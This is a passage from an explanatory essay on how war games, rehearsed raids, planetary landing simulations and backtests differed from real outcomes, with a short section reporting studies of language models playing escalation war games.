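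The attack came from commercial ships and from aircraft that kept radio silence. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they reached that number by asking how few losses would let Blue continue.

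In the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters about two errors in the model. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in permitted training lanes near the coast, and the software placed their simulated versions close to the enemy shore, where the navy says it would never fight. The staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

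A third fault had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience later removed every hit by such missiles from the results, which reduced the losses by only one ship, a cruiser. This suggests that the defeat didn't depend on this fault, but the check did not correct for the ships' position. The obvious test was to rerun the attack in the simulator with the ships farther out and their defences on. Kernan said he would prefer to run such experiments in simulation, because staff can reset a simulation and repeat it.

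Van Riper lost control of Red after the attack. From 29 July the exercise director's staff gave orders directly to Red's units, including which air-defence radars to leave on so that Blue could destroy them. Only Blue could start a fight at night. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red's troops surrender two of them. When Blue could not find Red's commander, they gave Blue his location every day until a raid killed him. Blue also fired 67 more ballistic-missile interceptors than could have existed by 2007.

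U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise a major milestone and the most realistic assessment of its concepts to date. Jones notes that the same report rates the loss of the fleet as only "moderately unsuccessful". Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome and told reporters that two of the four main concepts were not ready to go forward. He said the controllers had intervened because thousands of real troops were waiting and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, he explained, Blue could have waited for a chemical attack to disperse, but the exercise left no time for that, so Red could not use chemical weapons.

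That is a good reason to refloat a fleet. But Blue's later victories still aren't evidence, because the enemy had to follow Blue's timetable. Here the model was wrong, and the controllers also overruled the warning from its results without finding out how much of it would have held in a better model.

### The 2023 counteroffensive in Ukraine

In early 2023 the United States hosted tabletop exercises in Wiesbaden, Germany, for Ukrainian officers planning an offensive. America's top military officer described them as a way for the Ukrainians to learn by working through various scenarios, according to ThePrint's *US hosts war planning exercises in Germany for Ukraine*. In December 2023 The Washington Post reported that officers had played eight major games. In the best case, Ukrainian forces reached the Sea of Azov and cut off Russian troops in the south within 60 to 90 days, though the games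 also forecast that losses might reach 30–40%.

The fullest account of what followed is Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds's *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (2024). They worked with Ukraine's General Staff and say that their analysis is not impartial.

| The plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Break through the Russian lines within seven days | The first attacks failed, and Ukraine achieved none of the offensive's objectives |
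| Move fast enough to face six regiments, or about 30% of the Russian troops in the sector | Russia had time to use all 105,000 |
| Attack at night, straight after the artillery | The assault began about three hours late, after dawn |
| Threaten a crossing of the Dnipro to hold Russian troops there | Russia blew up a dam and flooded the river |

Minefields caused much of the damage. Explosive charges often cleared a lane only part of the way through. A mine or missile then disabled the leading vehicle, and the vehicles behind it could not turn round without leaving the lane. Russian artillery fired on the stranded columns. Drones targeted the Ukrainian guns, which kept them from moving forward, and attacked supplies coming up through the same narrow lanes.

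Delay made all this worse. Ukraine had outlined the offensive by September 2022, but its partners did not pledge most of the equipment until January, and only part of it arrived before the attack in June. Russia used the time to build three lines of defence and mobilise more troops. It also knew where the attack would come, partly because Ukraine had needed to publicise its plans in order to get weapons.

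Ukraine therefore never carried out the plan the officers had worked through. Its planners knew that their brigades were not ready to move that fast, so they hoped that a hard first blow would make Russian troops panic, as had happened near Kharkiv in 2022. Watling and colleagues call the original plan sound but the assumption of panic very optimistic. They may be right about the plan, but nobody tested it. If the newspaper's figures are right, the games had predicted heavy losses, but in an offensive that succeeded. The failure looks more like model error than an overruled warning, and much of the error came from inputs that had gone out of date.

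Some of it was easy to discover. An afternoon's field test would have shown that the mine-clearing vehicles overheated and shut down after ploughing for a while. Many crews had also trained on different versions of their vehicles from the ones they received. Other inputs changed too quickly to measure. The Excalibur guided shell was about 70% effective early in the war, but Russian jamming had cut the share hitting the chosen point to 6% by August 2023.

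### Language models as players and umpires

Eight large war games are a lot for human officers to play, but software can play that many in an afternoon. Researchers have therefore tried using language models as players and sometimes as the umpire.

An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, eight imaginary countries, all run by the same language model, chose actions over 14 simulated days, and another language model described the consequences. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison, and its models are now long out of date.

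In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did compare models with people. They ran a game about a crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models play the same teams. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but the models differed significantly from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models chose. When the models acted out a team's discussion, the members agreed with one another far too easily, so a Red team simulated this way would lack the stubborn, peculiar people who make a human one useful.

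More recent work has mostly compared models with one another. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Some, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way or surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when a game had a deadline.

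The two studies show that changing the model, or a single rule, can change the course of the simulated war. Neither had human players, so they can't show which model behaves most like a real government.

### What thousands of automated games would mend

Repeating a war game averages out luck. If the umpire on the *Yamato* got the number of hits by adding two dice, nine or more hits would come up in 28% of games, and the average over a thousand games would be about seven. But the bombers would never miss completely, because two dice can't total less than two.

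Automation would have helped Millennium Challenge more. With no troops waiting, the staff would not have needed to refloat the fleet to keep to a timetable. They could have rerun the attack a thousand times, varying the ships' distances and which defences worked, to see which changes saved the fleet. CIMSEC makes a similar case for playing many games under the same rules to learn how different factors relate, but notes that so many large games are hard to mount. For Ukraine, planners could have varied the starting date, the number of working mine-clearing vehicles and the speed of Russian reinforcement to find where the plan stopped working. They could then have checked those numbers again just before the attack. This is robust decision making again, and it too would miss any factor that nobody thought to vary.

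Automated Red teams might find some of these factors. However, the calculation about 20 Red teams assumed that the teams were independent, and a thousand copies of one language model are not. If the model never produces the decisive move, all thousand games will miss it, much as playing against copies of itself never prepared KataGo for loops. Using several different models and letting people play some of the games would help.

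A fast search would also be prone to model exploitation. Software playing Red in Millennium Challenge would soon have learned to attack ships that sat too close to shore with their defences off, and it would have won nearly every time. The staff would then have faced Kernan's problem in run after run, because each heavy defeat would have been partly due to an error in the simulator. To find out how much of the result would hold in a real battle, they would still have had to check the simulated ships against real ones.

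## Raids rehearsed on full-size replicas

A war game needs umpires to decide what happens when forces meet, but a raid on a single building is small enough to rehearse physically, on a full-size copy with the people and helicopters that will carry it out. The copy is a physical simulator, so nobody has to model gravity or how a man climbs through a window. The physics is nearly right, but the raid can still differ from the rehearsal because the builders got a detail wrong, the target has changed, or there is bad weather, a breakdown or a mistake on the night. Four American operations show how much these differences matter and which ones a planner could have found beforehand.

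### A fence in place of a wall

In May 2011, US Navy SEALs flew by helicopter to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The CIA says they had trained on an exact, life-size replica of the compound with movable parts. But according to Nellis Air Force Base, the team had trained with a chain-link fence where the real compound had high walls.

A hovering helicopter stays up by pushing air down. A member of the SEAL unit, quoted by SOFREP from Sean Naylor's book *Relentless Strike*, said this air escaped through the fence in rehearsal, but the solid walls at Abbottabad sent it back up into the rotor. A rotor caught in its own turbulent air loses lift, a condition called vortex ring state. A former special-operations pilot quoted by the Terrace Standard explained that a pilot can escape by flying forward and has plenty of time to do so at 2,000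 feet, but at 50 feet the helicopter hits the ground first. During the raid, the tail struck the wall, and the pilot drove the nose into the dirt to stop the aircraft from rolling over.

The fence was a structural error, and practising over it a hundred more times would not have revealed the danger. It was still a reasonable model of where the men could and could not run. The planners already knew that the real compound had high walls, which were one of the features that had made the CIA suspicious of it. If anyone had suspected that the walls could affect the helicopter as well as the men, covering part of the fence with plywood and hovering a helicopter beside it might have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

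The test would have needed the same modified helicopter with a full load. AVweb's *Bin Laden Raid* lists the extra weight of the helicopter's stealth equipment as a possible contributor to the loss of lift. It also gives a rival explanation, that the tail rotor clipped the wall, perhaps because an anti-radar coating on the windscreen made it hard to see out.

### Prisoners who had already left

Rehearsing on an exact replica of a building doesn't help if the people inside the real one have left. In May 1970, American analysts studying aerial photographs concluded that North Vietnam was holding prisoners of war in a camp at Son Tay, west of Hanoi. The CIA built a tabletop model that showed planners how the camp would look under different phases of the moon. The raiders used wooden posts and cloth to mark out the camp at full size at an air base in Florida.

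The Army historian Seals (2020) describes the training, which began on 9 September, in *Operation IVORY COAST, a "Mission of Mercy"*. The soldiers started with basic skills, then practised in daylight, at night and finally with the aircrews, for about 170 rehearsals in all. In the 20 October rehearsal, a navigation error made the ground force arrive three to seven minutes late. The aircrews flew more than 1,000 hours in preparation, partly because the transport planes guiding the helicopters had to fly only 10 knots above their stalling speed.

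On 21 November the lead helicopter reached the camp within 30 seconds of the planned time. It crash-landed inside the walls, as intended, but harder than expected because the trees had grown in the six months since planners first studied the photographs. The raiders searched every building, found no prisoners, and left after 27 minutes with two minor casualties. The North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners in July, before the first of the 170 rehearsals.

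Improving the replica could not have revealed this. The planners needed recent photographs of the camp and had trouble getting them. Mark Amidon, an Air Force officer, reports in *Groupthink, Politics, and the Decision to Attempt the Son Tay Rescue* (2005) that they sent eight low-flying drones. Six broke down or fell to anti-aircraft fire, and the other two failed to photograph the camp, one because it banked at the wrong moment and photographed the sky.

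There were still warnings that the prisoners had been moved. Photographs from August onwards showed less activity at the camp, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* (2018) says that high-altitude flights in early November suggested some had resumed. Two days before the raid, a usually reliable North Vietnamese official reported that the prisoners were elsewhere. An admiral's assistant later recalled that nobody had walked on the grass for ten days. On the last morning, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency brought two equal stacks of evidence, one suggesting the prisoners were there and the other that they were gone, and recommended going ahead.

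According to Amidon, he did so mainly because planners had put the chance of success at 95% or better. That figure covered getting in and out safely, which the raiders had rehearsed, but not the chance that the camp was empty. If the two stacks meant even odds that the camp held prisoners, the chance of bringing anyone home was about 0.95 × 0.5, or 48%. Raising the 95% to 99% through more practice would have added only two percentage points, while one clear sighting of prisoners or empty cells would have removed most of the uncertainty. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, wrote that no briefing leading to the decision had mentioned that the camp might be empty.

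Planners put far more effort into watching the target in a more recent raid, when US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. President Trump said the forces had practised in a house identical to Maduro's, including its steel, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the replica was in Kentucky. Fortune (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, as saying that the force had rehearsed for months and was ready by early December.

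Meanwhile, a small CIA team had been in Venezuela since August, studying Maduro's routine. *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces*, a Reuters report in Dawn, says the agency also had a source close to Maduro who could pinpoint him as the raid unfolded. The intelligence work took five months and the operation three hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Trump approved the raid four days before it happened, but planners advised waiting for less cloud. The raiders could use the replica to practice moving through the house, but only the source could tell them whether Maduro was in it that night. Most of this comes from officials in the first days after a success, so it is better evidence of what they prepared than of what went wrong.

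### Dust, breakdowns and a missing rehearsal

The attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran in April 1980 had no full rehearsal. Eight helicopters were to fly almost 600 nautical miles from an aircraft carrier to a desert site called Desert One. There they would refuel from C-130 transport aircraft, pick up the rescue troops and continue towards Tehran. The plan required at least six working helicopters to leave Desert One, but only five could. The most thorough account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), known as the Holloway report after the retired admiral who led the review.

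Units trained far apart and came together to practise parts of the plan. These exercises were useful in exposing problems, and one in December 1979 went so badly that commanders replaced nine helicopter pilots. But the whole force never practised the final plan together, and the last trial of the refuelling used two C-130s and four helicopters.

On the night, the first helicopter dropped out because of a warning light for a possible crack in a rotor blade. The crew landed, confirmed the warning and abandoned the aircraft, as the normal rules required. The same warning had appeared in training, but nobody had looked into it. Holloway's group later found that this type of helicopter had flown 38,216 hours without a cracked blade. The manufacturer also calculated that even a cracked blade would last about 15 hours at 130 knots. Rehearsal had revealed the problem, and the crew could have learned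 how small the risk was from an inquiry into maintenance records.

The other helicopters then flew into clouds of suspended dust. A table in the plan's weather annex listed how often such dust occurred, by place and month. But the forecasters had no direct contact with the pilots, who said nobody had warned them. A second helicopter lost some of its instruments and turned back about 25 minutes before it would have reached clear air. Its pilot later said he would have continued if he had known the weather at Desert One was good. A third arrived with a hydraulic leak that the crew could not repair in time.

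A full rehearsal in the American desert would not have revealed the dust unless some happened to blow in. The group concluded that a C-130 sent ahead along the route would have encountered the dust before the helicopters did. The commander could then have chosen to wait for another night.

A full rehearsal would have been more likely to expose the confusion on the ground. Some pilots did not know who was in charge, and the noise of 28 aircraft engines made it hard to hear anyone. The review group judged that better command arrangements would not have saved the mission, which was already short of helicopters. An official critique published by the State Department's Office of the Historian argues that the group's report understates the confusion, which the critique links to the lack of a full rehearsal. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck a C-130, and eight men died.

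Secrecy explains most of these gaps. The planners avoided a full rehearsal, an advance weather flight and radio calls between helicopters because each might have given the operation away. The group accepted that surprise was essential but thought the planners could have relaxed some of the restrictions safely. Even so, measuring conditions in advance can put a secret operation at risk, because people on the ground may notice a flight sent to check the weather. Rehearsals can attract attention too, though the risk is sometimes smaller than it seems. Seals and Amidon both write that the Son Tay raiders took their mock-up down every day to hide it. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls this a myth, because the cloth walls looked like nothing in particular from above.

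### Preparing for a failure without predicting its cause

Son Tay went well as a military operation partly because the raiders had practised for things going wrong. A helicopter carrying 22 men, including the deputy commander, landed by mistake at a similar compound 400 metres from the camp. In an analysis reproduced by Weapons and Warfare, William McRaven, the naval officer who later oversaw the bin Laden raid, writes that the pilot of another helicopter saw it was missing and put "Plan Green" into effect. This plan gave the missing group's tasks to the men who had arrived, and they had practised it so often that they only needed to hear its name to carry it out.

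The change did not go perfectly, because one group was out of radio contact and kept to its original tasks. After nine minutes the missing men arrived, and everyone returned to the basic plan. By luck, the missing men had landed at a compound full of armed men who might otherwise have attacked the raiders from behind.

Plan Green covered the loss of a helicopter for any reason, so the planners did not need to predict that a pilot would confuse two compounds in the dark. They only had to recognise that a helicopter might not arrive, whether because of engine failure, enemy fire or poor navigation. Many things can go wrong, but they have far fewer effects that matter to the plan. At Abbottabad, a larger helicopter held in reserve replaced the one that crashed, although the rehearsals had not revealed the problem with the wall. In Caracas, the raiders brought blowtorches in case Maduro shut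 himself in a steel safe room. Trump said they reached him before he could close it (WTOP, 2026).

A prepared response still needs spare capacity, and the Iran mission had too little. It sent eight helicopters and needed six. If each independently had a 75% chance of reaching Desert One in working order, at least six of the eight would arrive 68% of the time. With eleven, which the review group thought the carrier could have launched, the chance would rise to 97%. The extra helicopters would cover either a hydraulic leak or a faulty instrument, without anyone having to predict which would happen.

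Extra helicopters would help much less against the dust, which affected all the helicopters at once and made them up to 85 minutes late. The calculation assumes that helicopters fail independently, which isn't true in bad weather. The group recommended a larger force but said that even all its proposed changes together could not have guaranteed success.

Some failures also leave no way to achieve the mission's goal. Oettinger writes that the Son Tay raiders had practised every contingency they could imagine except coming home without a single prisoner. If they had rehearsed for an empty camp, they might have left sooner, but they still could not have found the prisoners.

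### Which raids people hear about

These cases may give a misleading idea of how often rehearsed raids work, because successful raids attract more attention. Between 1966 and 1970, American forces made 45 attempts to rescue prisoners in Cambodia, Laos and South Vietnam. They freed one man, who soon died of injuries his captors had inflicted, and few people remember those raids. McRaven built an influential theory of why special operations succeed, with repeated rehearsal as one of its principles. But the theory rests on eight case studies (Schroden 2020, *Why Special Operations?*), which McRaven chose from successful missions, according to Sandboxx's *'Spec Ops'*. If failed raids were rehearsed just as much, rehearsal would not explain why others succeeded, and a study of successes could not reveal this.

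The missing cases can also hide some of rehearsal's benefits. When a rehearsal shows that a plan is hopeless and the commander cancels it, the rehearsal has worked, but there is no raid to write about. The absence of secret operations from the record could make rehearsal look more or less useful than it is, by an unknown amount.

The count also depends on how success is defined. Son Tay is one of McRaven's eight cases, and he calls it the best modern example of a successful special operation because he judges the raiders on how they carried out their plan. By that standard, rehearsal worked almost as well as it could have, but the raid rescued no prisoners.

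## Landings on Mars, the Moon and Titan without a full trial

Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* explains why a Mars landing cannot be fully tested on Earth. Gravity on Mars is little more than a third of Earth's and the air is about a hundredth as dense, so a parachute or rocket engine made for Mars would perform differently on Earth. A lander also arrives at several kilometres per second. Engineers cannot step in during the landing, because radio signals take minutes to arrive.

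Engineers instead test the parts and simulate the whole:

1. Test each component on Earth as far as possible, and use the results to build a model of it.
2. Join the models into a simulator of the entire descent, using data from earlier missions for what nobody can measure on Earth.
3. Draw the uncertain quantities at random, such as wind, air density and the lander's exact starting position, and run the descent.
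4. Repeat this thousands of times, and compare the worst results with what the hardware can withstand.
5. If the margin is too small, change the design or the landing site and run the simulations again. Outside reviewers check the work along the way.

Engineers call these random repetitions Monte Carlo simulation. The runs test an existing design, whereas domain randomisation draws settings in the same way to train a policy.

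If a lander survives all of 8,000 simulated descents, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in that simulator is below about 1 in 2,700. But if there is a 2% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would destroy the lander, the real risk of losing it is at least about 2%, however many simulations they run.

### Curiosity's landing in 2012

NASA's Curiosity rover weighed nearly 900 kilograms, about five times as much as either of the two rovers that landed before it. Its capsule steered itself through the upper atmosphere and opened the largest supersonic parachute ever flown at Mars. For the last stage, a rocket-powered platform called the sky crane lowered the rover to the ground on cables, then flew away.

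Engineers had tested a full-size parachute in a wind tunnel at subsonic speeds and smaller copies at supersonic speeds. They had also field-tested the landing radar on Earth. The sky crane, which Way calls untested, first worked as a complete system on Mars.

NASA had already used the simulator for three Mars missions, and its method for calculating the forces between connected parts came from the one used to land the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. For Curiosity, the team modelled 14 separate bodies, including the parachute, the heat shield and eight weights that the capsule dropped on the way down. Each run used random values for 682 quantities.

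Curiosity landed 2.4 kilometres from its target, closer than about three-quarters of the 8,001 simulated landings in Way's comparison. Every scheduled event happened within seven seconds of its average predicted time. The table shows some measurements that matched the predictions and some that did not. Way treats a difference of more than three standard deviations as a significant disagreement.

| Measurement | In flight | Standard deviations from the prediction | Consequence |
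|---|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration on entry | 12.6 g | 0.5 below | None |
| Fastest rotation under the parachute | 69° per second | 1.0 above | None |
| Time from entry to the start of steering | 45.9 seconds | 3.8 below | Steering began early and corrected the course |
| Time from the final roll to opening the parachute | 19.25 seconds | 3.2 above | The capsule lost an extra 340 metres of height |
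| Final wait for touchdown | 9.7 seconds | 2.6 above | A softer landing than planned |

The capsule slowed down about 20% more strongly than expected in the thin upper air, so it began steering sooner than in any of the simulated landings. This had no lasting effect because the steering software reacted to the measured deceleration. The lost altitude did no harm because the landing site was low enough to leave plenty of altitude to spare.

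The gravity error behind the long final wait was potentially more dangerous. While the rover hung below the sky crane, the radar could use only two of its six beams, so the software calculated the vertical speed partly from an assumed value for gravity. Real gravity at the site was slightly weaker, and the rover touched down about 0.1 metres per second slower than the planned 0.75. An equal error in the other direction would have raised the touchdown speed to the safe limit of 0.85 or beyond.

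The simulator's gravity model was nearly as simple as the one on board, which probably helped to hide the problem. A much more detailed model already existed, and when the team put it into the simulator after the landing, the slowest simulated touchdown speeds fell by 0.08 metres per second. The team could have found this weakness without any new measurements, but only if someone had suspected that such a small difference in gravity could matter.

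The agreement was also good partly because the team avoided conditions that are hard to model. Parachutes shake a capsule more violently at higher speeds. The low landing site gave Curiosity more air to slow down in, so the team could lower the planned parachute-opening speed from 2.05 times the speed of sound to 1.7. NASA kept the simulation software for its next rover, Perseverance, which landed in 2021, according to *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*.

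### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) built a lander named Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission. It opened its parachute at about 2.05 times the speed of sound, the speed Curiosity's team had avoided, and crashed on 19 October 2016. ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, describes what went wrong:

1. The opening parachute shook the capsule, which briefly rotated faster than its motion sensor could measure.
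2. The sensor set a flag to show that it had reached its limit. The flag stayed on too long, and all that time the software assumed that the capsule was rotating at the limit in one direction.
3. Adding up this imaginary rotation gave a tilt that was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the capsule were almost upside down.
4. The radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would give an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.
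5. For more than five seconds the software detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. It then used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible, and kept the wrong tilt.
6. With an altitude below zero, the software released the parachute and soon shut off the thrusters. Schiaparelli fell 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

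ESA's simulator could not reproduce the violent shaking because its parachute model left out the rapid growing and shrinking of a parachute's open area at supersonic speeds. The inquiry found that this effect alone could explain the rotation. Randomising the model's other settings thousands of times therefore did not help. When NASA engineers simulated Schiaparelli's parachute for the inquiry with a more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in a considerable number of runs. NASA's earlier flights and wind-tunnel tests had already pointed to such motion. An independent simulation before launch would probably have exposed the danger.

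Some of ESA's own simulation runs had produced rotations above 150 degrees per second, a hint of the problem, but nobody examined what would happen if several conditions were a little worse at once. Tolker-Nielsen recommends adding this kind of worst-case analysis, because Monte Carlo results become meaningless when one of the underlying models is too far from reality.

Engineers could have found the problem with the flag through an inexpensive test, by spinning a sensor past its limit and timing how long the flag stayed on. They believed it stayed on for 15 milliseconds, which at 200 degrees per second would have produced an error of only about 3 degrees. Nobody checked this when the sensor arrived or tested afterwards how it behaved at its limit. The laboratory copy of the lander's electronics included a sensor, but engineers used it only to check the wiring and could not make it register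 simulated motion. Investigators ran tests beyond the limit after the crash.

The inquiry concluded that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely and nobody would have found the other faults. ESA might then have taken the landing as proof that the parachute model was correct, even though it was badly wrong.

A larger real test would not necessarily have helped. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop, but that drop would have been slower than sound and so would not have produced the violent shaking, just as the short pushes never reached the oil on the table.

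The lander could also have survived without a better parachute model. An altitude cannot be negative, and a lander cannot go from 3.7 kilometres up to below the ground in one second. A rule that rejected such results would have caught the error whatever its cause, though the software would still have needed another way to land. The inquiry thought the software could have estimated the tilt from the radar.

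### Parachutes that tore in real tests

NASA knew more about supersonic parachutes than ESA did because it had tested full-size ones at supersonic speeds for the Viking landers of the 1970s. But for the next few decades, teams reused the basic design and qualified new versions at lower speeds, without new full-size supersonic tests. The parachutes got larger, their materials changed and their safety margins shrank, yet each one worked at Mars, including Curiosity's.

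In 2014 and 2015 NASA's Low-Density Supersonic Decelerator project tested a new parachute design high above Earth. Engineers can test parachutes for Mars there because the air is about as thin as on Mars, and gravity matters little in the second or so that a parachute takes to open. A balloon lifted a saucer-shaped vehicle, which then accelerated to supersonic speed. The first parachute ripped apart early in its inflation. The second opened fully, or nearly so, at almost two and a half times the speed of sound, then tore a split second later, SpaceNews reported.

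The design methods engineers had relied on for nearly 40 years predicted neither failure. Passing a test at low speed evidently did not guarantee that a parachute would survive supersonic inflation. Seven years after the second flight, Cadieux, Angel and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Supersonic Parachutes For Mars Entry, Descent & Landing*, still described the cause as poorly understood. The leading explanation was that the new shape produced more severe stresses than the older one. If so, engineers had been too ready to apply evidence from a long run of successes with one family of parachutes to another.

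These tests cost far more than the probes that helped robots. *Huge Supersonic Parachute Ripped to Shreds in NASA 'Flying Saucer' Test* reported that NASA had budgeted $230 million for three flights and predicted that a fourth would be needed.

The failures made NASA doubt the older design too. Before sending Perseverance to Mars, it tested full-size parachutes of that design on three small-rocket flights in 2017 and 2018, and all three survived. The peak load was 32,400 pounds of force on the first flight and almost 70,000 on the third, which was the fastest inflation of a parachute that size. Engineers have since used the measurements to check new simulations of how parachutes inflate.

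In these flights, the rocket section ahead of the parachute was less than a metre wide. Perseverance's capsule was 4.5 metres wide and disturbed the air behind it far more, so NASA still depended on models to judge how much the difference would matter.

### A crater rim on the way to the Moon

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023. The descent went to plan until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the altitude measured by the lander's laser suddenly rose by the same amount. The reading was correct, but because it differed sharply from the software's estimate, the software treated it as a sensor fault and ignored the laser from then on (ispace, 2023).

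When the software's altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending at around 1 metre per second until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

ispace had included the rule to protect the lander if the laser failed. The rule made sense for the original landing site, a plain with few craters, where a sudden jump of 3 kilometres probably would have meant a broken sensor. But ispace moved the site after a major design review in February 2021, to get more value from the mission for itself and its customers, according to SpaceNews. It kept the rule, which no longer suited the ground along the new route.

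The simulations could easily have contained this error. They used real maps of the Moon, but ispace had done most of its testing for the old site, Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, citing the company's briefing. Mehta writes that ispace chose the new site only a month before the December 2022 launch, whereas the company's statement says only that the change came after the review. Either way, the maps showed the rim, and it was a fixed part of the route, so one simulated descent over the right terrain would probably have been enough to expose the error, without any random draws.

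Schiaparelli failed after its software accepted an impossible altitude, which it had no rule to reject. The ispace lander failed after a rule for rejecting implausible altitudes discarded a correct one. In both cases the instrument pointing at the ground was right, and the error was in the lander's estimate of its own position or tilt. Such rules are useful only if the designers know which readings are plausible. A negative altitude is impossible anywhere, but whether the altitude can jump by 3 kilometres depends on the terrain.

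For its second attempt, ispace changed the software and chose the approach to the landing site more carefully. That lander also crashed, in 2025, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*.

### Testing Huygens on the way to Saturn

Landers usually fly for months before they land, and engineers can sometimes use that time to test the real hardware. ESA's Huygens probe travelled to Saturn aboard NASA's Cassini spacecraft and was to land on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. During its descent it would radio its data to Cassini, which would relay them to Earth.

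Cassini would be approaching Huygens at about 5.6 kilometres per second, and this motion would compress the signal. The effect, called the Doppler shift, is easy to calculate:

fractional change in frequency = *v*/*c*,

where *v* is the speed of approach and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The result is 19 parts per million. The engineers had allowed for this change in the frequency of the radio wave, but not for the matching change in the rate at which data arrived. Huygens sent about 16,000 coded symbols per second, so roughly 0.3 extra symbols would arrive each second. A receiver that could not adjust would be a whole symbol out of step after about three seconds.

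Cassini's receiver could not adjust enough. MathWorks' *A Model Recovery* explains that its design had worked on earlier missions at up to 2,000 bits per second. Huygens transmitted at 8,000, and nobody had changed the receiver setting to match. Engineers could not change it after launch.

Reviews and ground tests had missed the fault. A realistic test would have required taking apart and recertifying some of the equipment, and managers decided the risk did not justify the cost. NASA's reviewers had not seen the receiver's specifications, because the Italian company that built it regarded NASA's laboratory as a competitor. An inquiry later found no record that any reviewer had raised Doppler shift, according to The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster*.

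Boris Smeds, an ESA radio engineer, wanted to test the link during the flight. ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* (2005) recounts that managers first rejected the test as unnecessary. Smeds then found that NASA's ground stations already had nearly all the equipment, and he won approval six months later. The approved plan was to send only a plain radio tone, which would not have exposed the fault. Smeds persuaded the team to send imitation data as well.

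In February 2000 a station in California sent Cassini a signal that imitated Huygens during its descent, including the Doppler shift. Cassini's receiver lost data only when the signal included the shift. Because the test used the real receiver and simulated only Huygens, it did not depend on a model of the receiver. ESA's *Huygens communications link enquiry board report* (2000) says that tests on spare equipment on the ground confirmed the problem. Sending those spares a Doppler-shifted signal before launch could probably have revealed it.

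Without a fix, the mission would have lost 80–90% of its data, according to *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* (Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues, 2005). The team could not change the receiver, so it changed Cassini's route to reduce the Doppler shift. This shift depends on the spacecraft's relative speed along the line between them, so motion at 60 degrees to that line causes half as much shift as motion directly along it. The team moved Cassini's closest approach from 1,200 to 60,000 kilometres so that most of the relative motion would be sideways. It also planned to warm Huygens for four hours before the descent, to bring the probe's data clock closer to the rate the receiver could handle.

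The test was valuable partly because it came early. The team still had almost five years before the landing, and accurate navigation had left Cassini with spare fuel. If they had run the same test a week before arrival, they might have found the problem too late to save the mission.

The team also used test data to build a much more accurate model of the radio link, as in system identification, and simulated the new mission with it. When Huygens landed in January 2005, the link stayed within the predicted range. The clock was warmer than predicted, which happened to help. The model had not predicted that Huygens would reverse its spin about ten minutes into the descent, but the reversal did not harm the link. Every packet of data sent on one of its two radio channels during the planned mission reached Earth, but the other channel returned nothing because of a mistake in operating the spacecraft.

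## Trading models that passed their own tests

A market, unlike Mars, can react to what people do in it. But traders have decades of detailed records to rehearse on, which landing engineers lack. In a backtest, a program goes through past prices day by day, simulates the trades a strategy would have made, and adds up the profit. This takes seconds and risks no money, but it assumes that the future will resemble the record and that the strategy's own trades would not have changed the prices.

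### The best of many backtests

Investors often summarise a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would be pleased with.

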